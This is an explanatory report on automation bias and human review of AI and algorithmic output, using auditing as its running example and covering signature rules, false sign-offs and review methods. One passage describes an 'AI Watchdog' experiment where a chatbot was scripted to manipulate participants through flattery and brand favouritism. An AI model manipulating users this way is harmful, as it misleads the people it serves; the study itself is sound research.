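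The setting also affects which mistake people make, possibly because they tend to do whatever takes least effort. Participants in the advice experiments usually had their own answer or a figure from the client, so they could ignore the AI without doing any more work. Someone reviewing a draft has to write something else if they reject it, but can accept it with no work. The same audit manager might therefore dismiss an AI system's warning that a client's estimate is too high and approve an AI-drafted memo that contains an error. No experiment described here tested the same people in both situations, but the explanation fits Beck and colleagues' finding that participants objected less when objecting took more work.

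Scepticism alone does not solve the problem. Beck and colleagues found that participants with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. This tradeoff improved accuracy in a task where four of the seven figures were wrong, but it could reduce accuracy with a better tool.

In a hypothetical example, a trusting reviewer finds 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct items, while a sceptical reviewer finds 70% and wrongly rejects 25%. If four of seven items contain errors, the sceptic judges 72% of items correctly and the trusting reviewer 67%. If two of 100 items contain errors, the sceptic judges 75% correctly and the trusting reviewer 89%. The sceptic still finds more of the errors, which an audit firm might prefer, but each false alarm takes time to resolve.

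### Expertise and realistic tasks

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) most directly challenges the pessimistic results. It compares studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Nine studies found automation bias. The four that did not had all recruited experts in the relevant field and given them tasks like those in their jobs. Three others with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. Five of the nine had used online workers, some of whom judged matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

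Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias came from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's output properly. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly. If this explanation is right, the results of Beck and colleagues' experiment would reveal little about auditors. However, Beck and colleagues saw signs that their participants were trying hard, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference.

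A count of studies is weak evidence of an effect's size, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. The medical experiments also limit the argument, because Biro's physicians, the physicians in Pakistan and the mammogram readers accepted many errors even though they were all qualified and their tasks resembled their daily work.

Expertise helps in most of the comparisons. The most experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. In the pathology experiment, experts with more years of practice relied less on the tool, as did those who had felt more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident while using the tool relied on it more. A manager who feels sure about a memo after reading an AI draft may have gotten that confidence from the draft.

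How often professionals miss errors also depends on the kind of question. Most of the studies in which Ziadeh and Knoche found automation bias involved predictions, where nobody can yet check the answer and the data leave out much of what matters. An auditor reviewing an AI-drafted forecast for an impairment test faces both problems, while an auditor reviewing a summary of a signed lease can check it against the lease.

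### Time, effort, rare errors and fluent prose

Time pressure may cause professionals to miss errors, but the evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. Under the limit, experts did not abandon correct answers for wrong ones more often, but they gave more weight to the tool, and their wrong answers were further from the truth. In earlier research on other automated systems, some people relied more on the system when hurried and others relied on it less.

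The time it takes to check AI output may matter more for drafted work. Computer scientist Sarah Preum and colleagues studied AI-drafted replies on a real patient portal, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details can leave physicians with more editing. A reviewer who edits thoroughly could then lose the time the draft was meant to save. Editing less is the easiest way to keep that time, and a busy manager may do so without deciding to.

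It is harder to stay alert for errors when they are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians' vigilance declined because most of the drafts were fine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Beck and colleagues tried to influence trust by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, but saw no effect on the rest. Three examples may be too few to form a habit. An audit manager who approves five memos a day from a tool that gets one in 100 wrong would see an error about once a month.

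Fluent prose is the least tested of the likely reasons that professionals miss errors in AI drafts. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that a draft's confident tone makes reviewers less careful, but finds no direct test of this in the studies it covers. Such a test would put the same error into a polished draft and a clumsy one and compare how often reviewers catch it.

### Better models and real consequences

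The tools in these experiments were wrong far more often than a firm would accept today. The drafts in Biro's study had errors in 22% of cases, the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases after the first ten, and the altered recommendations in Pakistan had errors in 50%. Brodeur and colleagues found that AI working largely on its own reproduced only 37% of results, but they regard this as a lower bound, and newer models would probably do much better.

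If errors become rarer, reviewers may find a smaller share of them, but the final work could still improve. Suppose a better model reduced the share of faulty drafts in Biro's experiment from 22% to 2%, and the physicians became so complacent that they caught none of the errors. Errors would reach 2% of patients, compared with 15% before. The danger is that a firm might still count the review as a safeguard and therefore use the tool for riskier work.

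The remaining errors may also be of kinds that reviewers catch less often. A strong model seldom misspells a drug name or confuses two digits, the mistakes reviewers find most easily. If most of the remaining errors are ones of concept or omission, the 31% catch rate for broken definitions may be a better guide than the 82% rate for spelling mistakes. Under-reliance also does more harm as models improve, because a reviewer who overrides the tool is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

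None of the physicians or auditors in the simulations could harm a patient, lose a licence or face a lawsuit. People who are accountable for the result may check more carefully, and the heavy editing in the live pilots is consistent with that. Real clinics and audits also have pressures that experiments leave out. The manager who reviews the memo on the board minutes has other memos waiting, whereas the Dutch auditors worked on paper in a room with nothing else to do.

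## Does requiring a signature make people check?

Unlike the participants in those experiments, a signatory can lose their licence, and regulators often assume that this risk makes signatories careful. But a required signature might settle who takes the blame if the work is wrong, make people work harder before they sign, or give outsiders useful information about who was in charge.

A rule can do one of these without the others. In the imaginary audit, the regulator can discipline the partner over the missing legal claim even if the partner never opened the minutes. The rule has then assigned blame, but the memo still omits the claim. Finding the claim in time would require extra effort, and the evidence that signatures produce extra effort is mixed.

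### Naming the audit partner in Britain and America

British audit reports used to carry only the firm's signature. For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, the partner leading the audit had to sign in their own name. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British companies' accounts and audit fees before and after the change, and with those of similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

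Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so Carcello and Li used indirect signs of it, including abnormal accruals. Accruals are entries for income and costs that have not yet become cash, and they are abnormal to the extent that a statistical model of the business cannot explain them. Large abnormal accruals may mean managers have manipulated profits. In the first year of the rule, abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies met an earnings threshold, such as reporting a small profit instead of a small loss. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts, and reported earnings became more informative. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more work or charged for greater personal risk.

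The American rule was weaker. In 2009 the PCAOB considered making partners sign the audit report in their own names, partly because it believed that "the act of signing itself" would affect them psychologically. Audit firms objected that their partners were already accountable and would face more lawsuits. Under the compromise, Rule 3211, partners still sign in the firm's name. The firm names the partner in a separate document, Form AP, which can appear on the PCAOB's website up to 35 days after the audit report is first filed with the SEC. The rule applies to reports issued from 31 January 2017.

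Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher audit quality, higher fees and faster audits in the first year. But they compared each company only with itself a year earlier, so anything else that changed in 2017 could have produced these results.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What’s in a Name?*, dealt with this problem by using control groups. (Chan Li worked on the British study too.) One group consisted of large companies that had already identified their audit partner in published recordings or transcripts of their annual meetings. If being named makes partners more careful, the new rule should have changed their behaviour less. Another group had audit reports from the seven months before the rule took effect. The estimated effect of the rule is a difference in differences:

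(change for newly named partners) − (change for the control group)

If a sign of poor auditing fell from 10% to 8% among newly named partners and from 9% to 7% in the control group, the rule's estimated effect would be zero, because both rates fell by two percentage points. Comparing only the newly named partners before and after the rule would make it look as if the rule had improved their audits.

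That is roughly what happened. Several signs of quality improved over time, but on eight of nine measures the change was not significantly different from that in the control groups. The exception was that companies recognized bad news in their earnings sooner, relative to good news. Fees rose about 4% more than in the control group that had already named its partners, but not significantly more than in the other group. For the other eight measures, the study could rule out only effects larger than a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much companies ordinarily differ, so small benefits remain possible.

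The British and American results may differ because a British partner signs the report itself, while an American partner's name appears later on a form that few people read. American partners also had less room to improve if inspections and private lawsuits already worried them. Cunningham and colleagues note that Britain, by contrast, does not allow class actions. Earlier research found no substantial change in audit quality after the Netherlands made partners sign, which counts against the view that a personal signature is enough.

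The British rule also took effect during a financial crisis, when auditors had many other reasons to be cautious. Foreign companies went through the crisis too, but comparing them with British companies helps only if it affected both groups in much the same way. None of these studies observed checking directly. A partner might respond to the rule by reading more of the file, or by giving difficult clients more qualified reports without reading any more of it.

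### What outsiders learn from a name

Naming the audit partner could help investors even if it did not change how the partner worked, because they could look up the partner's earlier audits. But investors do not seem to have found the names disclosed in the United States very informative. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms naming partners appeared.

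British results are more favourable. Liu (2017) found that financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings became more accurate after the signature rule, including when compared with a control sample. Liu attributes part of the improvement in what analysts knew to better audits, so the benefit to outsiders may not come from the name alone.

Publishing names might also do harm. In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye built a theoretical model in which disclosure helps other employers identify talented partners. An audit firm may then assign partners to less suitable clients to hold back their careers, which lowers audit quality. The model shows only that this could happen.

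A reader of an AI-drafted deliverable would want to know how it was drafted and who checked it. The partner's name does not show whether a tool wrote the memo on the minutes, whether anyone compared the memo with the minutes, or whether that person was a manager or a first-year associate.

### Chief executives' certificates

When the PCAOB proposed a partner signature, it pointed to the certificates that American chief executives and finance chiefs have had to sign since 2002. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires both officers to certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it and know of no material untruth in it. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the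 act was wilful.

In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that the market barely reacted, perhaps because investors already knew which companies to distrust. But Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that bank shares rose. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to assess, so investors may have learned more from a certificate.

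The evidence on behaviour is harder to interpret. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies manipulated accruals less after the Act but altered profits more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending towards the end of a year. An accountant can't reject a real spending cut as a false entry. The Act also created the PCAOB and required reports on internal control, so neither change can be attributed to the certificates alone.

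Signatories have also proved harder to hold responsible than the text of the Act suggests. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a large fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005 after the defence argued that subordinates had hidden it from him. When liability depends on what the signatory knew, certification gives less protection against signatories who don't check.

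That is one reason the officers must also certify that they evaluated the controls. Many companies have lower managers sign similar certificates, so that the chief executive has something to rely on. This can lead people who know the figures to check them properly. It can also lead everyone to sign by relying on the person below, as the partner and the manager do in the imaginary audit.

### Sign-offs for work nobody did

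Audit files contain thousands of smaller signatures. American rules require the file to show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. Recording a step as complete without completing it is called premature sign-off.

In a late-1970s survey for the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, an inquiry set up by the AICPA, more than half of the auditors who responded admitted that they had at some point signed for a required step without finishing it or recording the omission. Later surveys usually asked about a wider range of shortcuts. *A Survey of Time Budget Pressure and Irregular Auditing Practices Among Newly Qualified UK Chartered Accountants* (Willett and Page, 1996) found that only 22% of respondents had never used an irregular method to speed up a test, such as replacing an awkward item in a sample with an easier one. *A Survey of Time Budget Pressure and Reduced Audit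 Quality Among Australian Auditors* (Coram, Ng and Woodliff, 2003) found that 63% of senior auditors sometimes did things that reduced audit quality.

These figures count people rather than sign-offs, so someone who skipped one step in five years counts the same as someone who skips one every week. The surveys therefore cannot give the share of sign-offs that are false. They are also old, and electronic files now record who signed and when, though not whether that person did the work.

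Time budgets are the most common explanation. A manager allots hours to each part of the audit, and staff who exceed them look inefficient. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, surveyed senior auditors at large firms in Ireland and found more shortcuts where budgets were harder to meet. Staff also worked hours they did not record. The unrecorded work protects the quality of the current audit but makes the budget look adequate, so the next team again gets too few hours.

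An AI tool could make the problem worse if the firm cuts the time budget by more than the tool saves. Suppose reading the manufacturer's minutes takes four hours and writing a memo takes two. The firm buys a tool that writes the memo and cuts the budget from six hours to one, although its policy still requires someone to read the minutes. The associate can exceed the budget, leave three or more hours unrecorded, or sign without reading. An associate who skips the reading now still has a finished memo to file, which wasn't possible before the tool.

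Regulators do find false sign-offs. In 2021 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 after staff changed their computer clocks to backdate sign-offs, though they may well have done the work. In May 2024, in a far more serious case affecting more than 1,500 filings, the SEC barred the American firm BF Borgers from auditing public companies. According to the SEC, staff copied the previous year's audit papers and changed the dates. The files recorded planning meetings that never happened and approvals that neither the partner nor the second, independent reviewer had given.

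That independent reviewer is meant to guard against a careless partner. Under the PCAOB's standard on engagement quality review, AS 1220, a qualified person outside the audit team evaluates the team's significant judgements before the firm issues its report. The reviewer talks to the partner and reads selected documents but does not repeat the audit. PCAOB inspection staff published a Spotlight on these reviews in October 2023 because they kept finding problems with them. Inspectors often found a serious deficiency in an area that the reviewer had approved. These findings show that a partner and a reviewer can both sign off on inadequate work. They do not show how often reviewers miss problems in an ordinary audit, because inspectors choose many of their files for looking risky.

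### Accountable for accuracy or for speed

Experiments can separate accountability from everything else that changes with a new law. Some of the best known used a simulated flight. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a version in which students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed about four of them, though they knew the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the aid was useful the rest of the time.

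In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether people would do better on this kind of task if they had to justify their performance afterwards. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and obeyed fewer wrong instructions than students who were not accountable. Accountability for response times or for staying on the target did not have this benefit.

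An audit firm can have accountable staff and still get little checking. The partner is responsible for the opinion, but the associate may be judged mostly on the hours the work takes. The firm makes the associate accountable for speed if the associate's appraisal covers the budget but not the errors that got through.

Professionals may also respond less than students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test with airline pilots in a simulator, and telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable, so it does not show that a firm can create the feeling with a rule. Telling pilots they were accountable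 may have added little because pilots already share their passengers' risk. The same may have been true of American audit partners, who already faced inspectors and lawsuits when Form AP was introduced.

Accountability helped in an experiment on identifying friends and enemies in simulated combat. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not when they were held accountable.

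The main doubt is whether such effects would last through a busy season in an audit firm. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that the experimenter was usually in the room as an authority figure, and that most experiments were short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In Wilkins's own test without an authority figure, half of the 40 participants expected an interview after a computer game, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, all of them scores or choices in the game. Expecting an interview did not significantly change how prepared people felt to justify their decisions.

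Wilkins also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, who found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. Auditors know in advance that they will have to sign, but an associate often knows the answer the manager hopes for and may look for ways to defend it instead of testing it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, raise this concern about financial reporting, where managers may choose the advice they expect others to value.

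Signatures may still influence people, but there is no good reason to expect much from moving the signature line. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Their evidence included the mileage that car insurance customers had declared. The same researchers and two colleagues failed to replicate the effect in 2020. A year later, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

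### Clerks who almost never overrode a computer

Governments and companies often require a person to approve an algorithm's decisions. Poland did so in 2014, when its job centres began to sort unemployed people into three categories. A program scored each person on 24 items, such as age, disability and interview answers. The category determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. About a third fell into the lowest category, for which most job centres had little to offer.

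Clerks could accept or change each result, but early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they changed just under one in 100. Most lacked the time to consider a case in detail, and they feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The rules also made it hard to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a German research institute.

The clerks' fear suggests that blame can reduce checking. A clerk who accepts a wrong score has followed the system, but has made a personal mistake if they change a score and turn out to be wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the same fear among the reasons operators leave a system's output alone, along with feeling unqualified to challenge a complex system. An audit associate who rewrites an AI memo takes a similar risk if the firm has certified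 the tool and the manager likes its work.

Not every such failure comes from the individual reviewer's psychology. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, found that policy, organization, professional norms and the technology all shaped how clerks supervised it. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies oversight, similarly observes that the people who review Google's decisions to ban email accounts have many cases and a tight schedule.

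Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna approved denials in bulk, the news organization ProPublica reported in March 2023. A Cigna program compared the treatment in each claim with a list of treatments the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. It sent mismatches to company doctors to deny, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that approving 50 denials took ten seconds.

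Cigna replied that the program was a simple way to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, that it did not use AI, and that patients had already received the treatment. Those points bear on how much harm the denials did, but 1.2 seconds is still too short to open a patient's file. The doctors' approval identified someone to answer for each denial but added no medical judgement to what the program had done.

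### Does human approval legitimize bad tools?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. Green also concluded that, because the policies look like safeguards, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools and for vendors and agencies to shift the blame to front-line staff. Green proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could use the tool only with democratic approval.

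People can sometimes oversee algorithms. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores calls that report possible child neglect or abuse, to help staff decide which ones to investigate. A technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been, and found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff had been less likely to follow the wrong ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could also judge by the caller's account and other records. Green discusses this case as an exception to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms.

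Overrides can also do harm, so more of them does not always mean better oversight. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where a risk score came with a recommendation. Judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Whether oversight rules legitimize bad tools is harder to test, because we would need to know what an agency would have done without the rule. The Polish government presented its program as an advisory tool and left the final say to clerks. But campaigners sued for the scoring rules, the state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the constitutional court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used. The government then decided to scrap it. The clerks' approval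 may have helped the tool to start, but other institutions stopped it. This fits Green's preference for institutional oversight better than it fits the idea that a human approver protects a tool from all criticism.

In an audit firm, a signature requirement could legitimise a flawed tool through ordinary decisions. A central team might accept a tool that misses 10% of relevant matters on the grounds that a manager reviews every memo, while managers review lightly because the central team has tested the tool.

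The best objection to Green's reading of cases like Poland is that few overrides might simply mean that the tool is usually right. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct outputs that they override by mistake, the override rate is:

e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different situations can produce the same rate, as these invented figures show.

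| Situation | Outputs wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewers | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Poor tool, reviewers who rarely object | 20% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| Weak tool, reviewers who object at random | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10.8% |

The Polish evidence suggests that the profiling tool was not a good one. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted changes to it. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the tool's designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their own analysis. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traced discrepancies between the program and the law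 it was meant to apply. None of these sources shows what share of people the program put in the wrong category, and reasonable clerks might disagree about which category was right. The override rate also understates how much people intervened, because staff sometimes adjusted results to suit the unemployed person, and some applicants learned which answers led to a better category.

The Allegheny researchers could tell that staff were exercising judgement because they knew which scores were wrong and could compare how often staff overrode right and wrong scores. An audit firm can do a rougher check with figures it may already have. If a tool leaves something important out of 5% of its memos in certification tests, and managers make a substantive change to only 1% of memos, the managers are catching at most a fifth of the omissions, even if every change repairs one.

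## Which ways of reviewing find more errors?

If a firm's managers catch few of an AI tool's errors, the firm can change what the managers see first, what they must write down, or who checks the work after them. Researchers have tested most of these changes, mainly on clinicians, students and paid online participants. Many of the experiments measured how often people followed bad AI advice, so their results only roughly indicate how often a reviewer would catch an error in a draft.

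### Forming a view before reading the draft

Auditors already use this method on figures. For an analytical procedure, they set an expectation and decide how large a difference from it they would investigate. Suppose the manufacturer in the imaginary audit had 200 employees on average pay of £30,000 last year and then gave everyone a 4% rise. The auditor expects wages of £6.24 million, so a recorded figure of £6.9 million needs an explanation. An auditor who saw the £6.9 million first might have assumed it included overtime and not investigated.

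The FRC suggests that reviewers of AI output may do something similar. For example, if the tool has drafted a list of audit risks, the reviewer may independently list potential risks and compare the two lists for omissions.

Whether physicians consulted an AI before or after writing their own answers made little overall difference in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group could consult the AI from the start. The other wrote down its own answers, pasted them into the tool and then revised them. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians' answers before seeing the AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that consulted the AI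 first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the other group.

This is weak evidence against forming a view first, because the AI scored 87% on its own, and people who defer to a tool that is usually right will do well on average. A reviewer's own view matters most when the tool is wrong, and average scores don't separate out those cases. Everett and colleagues also cite an earlier radiology study by Fogliato and colleagues, in which seeing the AI's findings first anchored people's judgement.

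The trial also found that seeing the physician's answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 published hospital cases. When they added notes from a fictitious clinician who had not thought of the right diagnosis, the models became less likely to include it in their own lists. The average drop was 5.4 percentage points. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while some newer models hardly changed. A reviewer should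 therefore write down their own view but keep it out of the prompt.

People can also become too attached to their first answer. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* that clinicians tended to anchor on the diagnoses they had listed before seeing the AI's. An auditor who has decided that the minutes contain nothing important may dismiss a correct warning in the memo.

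In Everett and colleagues' trial, writing answers first added only about a minute to a ten-minute case. But a manager would have to read the meeting minutes, as with reperformance, so a firm could reserve this method for documents in which an omission would do the most harm.

### Questions the reviewer must answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue, such as entering their own answer before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such steps with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 participants. The forcing steps significantly reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) points out that these steps also made people follow less of the correct advice. People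 who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the steps, so they might mostly help reviewers who are already careful.

Later results are less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a task much closer to professional review. In five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors, 214 participants judged whether AI-drafted plans and documents were ready to use. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, a second had to say how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

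No group judged the drafts significantly better than the control group did. Participants who identified assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the what-if question, but they gave less accurate feedback than the control group after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and differences between tasks. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, although the researchers detected no benefit from it. Reviewers' opinions of a new checklist may therefore be a poor guide to whether it works.

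Requiring people to write did not help in *AI Watchdog* (2026) either. In this experiment, 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Participants who got no warnings followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations, while those who saw a warning beside each suspicious message followed 53.7%. Another group saw the same warnings but had to write a reply to each one, and did not do detectably better than the group without warnings. The researchers suggest that writing the reply may have used up attention that participants needed for the message itself, but they did not test this.

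The closest auditing rule requires auditors to evaluate a specialist's significant assumptions, which suggests asking reviewers specific questions. A reviewer can answer "Have you considered whether this memo is complete?" without opening the minutes, whereas "Which page records the lender's waiver?" is harder to answer without looking. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of question, but a specific question at least produces an answer that someone else can check.

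### Citations to exact passages

The most encouraging evidence comes from debt collection cases in Los Angeles. If a person sued by a debt collector does not respond, the court can order them to pay by default judgment, after its staff have checked that the collector's documents meet the legal requirements. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County manually review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. It found that 4% had defects serious enough to prevent judgment altogether and that in 10% a separate requirement on the amount owed should have reduced the judgment.

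The researchers built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each legal requirement and links to the supporting passages, highlighted in the original file. An LLM first extracts quotations from the case file. A program then searches for each quotation in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The LLM then writes its recommendation using the remaining quotations. The search prevents the tool from using an invented quotation, though the tool could still misread a real one.

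The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases for up to ten minutes each. The assistant raised average accuracy from about 88% to 94% and cut the average time per requirement by 26%. Students who used it made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment, both of which require searching many pages. The assistant hardly changed the number of errors about whether the request for judgment matched the original complaint.

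Worledge and colleagues' results imply that unassisted students found 67 of the 89 defects in the cases they reviewed, while assisted students found 75. Assisted students also wrongly rejected fewer valid items, roughly 70 instead of 130, so most of their improvement in accuracy came from fewer wrong rejections. Six of the eight additional defects concerned a single requirement, which makes the gain in the number of defects found less certain than the gain in accuracy.

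The assistant was more accurate than the unassisted students on every requirement, which explains part of the improvement. Students also caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that an unassisted student got right. No group saw recommendations without citations, so the citations' contribution cannot be separated out. In an earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues describe, Nielsen and colleagues gave law students legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

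Even the unassisted students did better than the court. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The students had more time and a checklist of requirements. Giving reviewers such a checklist would cost a court or an audit firm very little.

Opening a cited passage, like tracing a figure in the accounts back to an invoice, does not reveal omissions. The Los Angeles assistant reduces this problem because it must address every requirement, so a missing sworn declaration appears as a failed item. A memo on board minutes could likewise have fixed headings for lawsuits, loans and major customers, with a cited passage or "none found" under each. The reviewer would then know which absences to check, though the memo could still omit an important matter outside those headings.

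### Explanations

When a tool explains its reasoning, people often trust its output more without getting better at finding its errors. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people assign to LLMs, cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate an LLM's answers were. Auditors face a similar problem with specialists, who can explain a valuation method persuasively and still use the wrong discount rate.

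Explanations do help people catch AI errors in some tasks. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested 264 people on finding the shortest path through a network and another 210 on correcting spelling and grammar in short texts. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions the most, and partial explanations also helped. Spelling and grammar are unusual because a reader can often compare the explanation directly with the sentence.

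According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the tool writes "The lease runs for eight years because clause 14 gives an option to extend and the tenant has installed fixed racking", the auditor can check the clause and the racking. An explanation such as "The lease term is reasonable in view of the overall circumstances" gives the auditor nothing to check, however long it is.

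### Withholding doubtful output

A tool could also withhold the answers it is likely to get wrong and leave those decisions to a person. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. An AI model estimated the likelihood of each condition.

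Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the model's predictions or only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. They could hide every wrong prediction because they already knew the right diagnoses. They also hid a few correct predictions to make the test more realistic.

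The table shows results for the conditions where the model's predictions were potentially harmful. A missed treatment is one that the patient needed but the clinician did not give.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

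Hiding the wrong predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy and brought unnecessary treatments back to about their original level. But clinicians still missed far more needed treatments than when they worked without AI. They had all ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Some may still have assumed that it did, or concentrated on the conditions for which the model gave a prediction.

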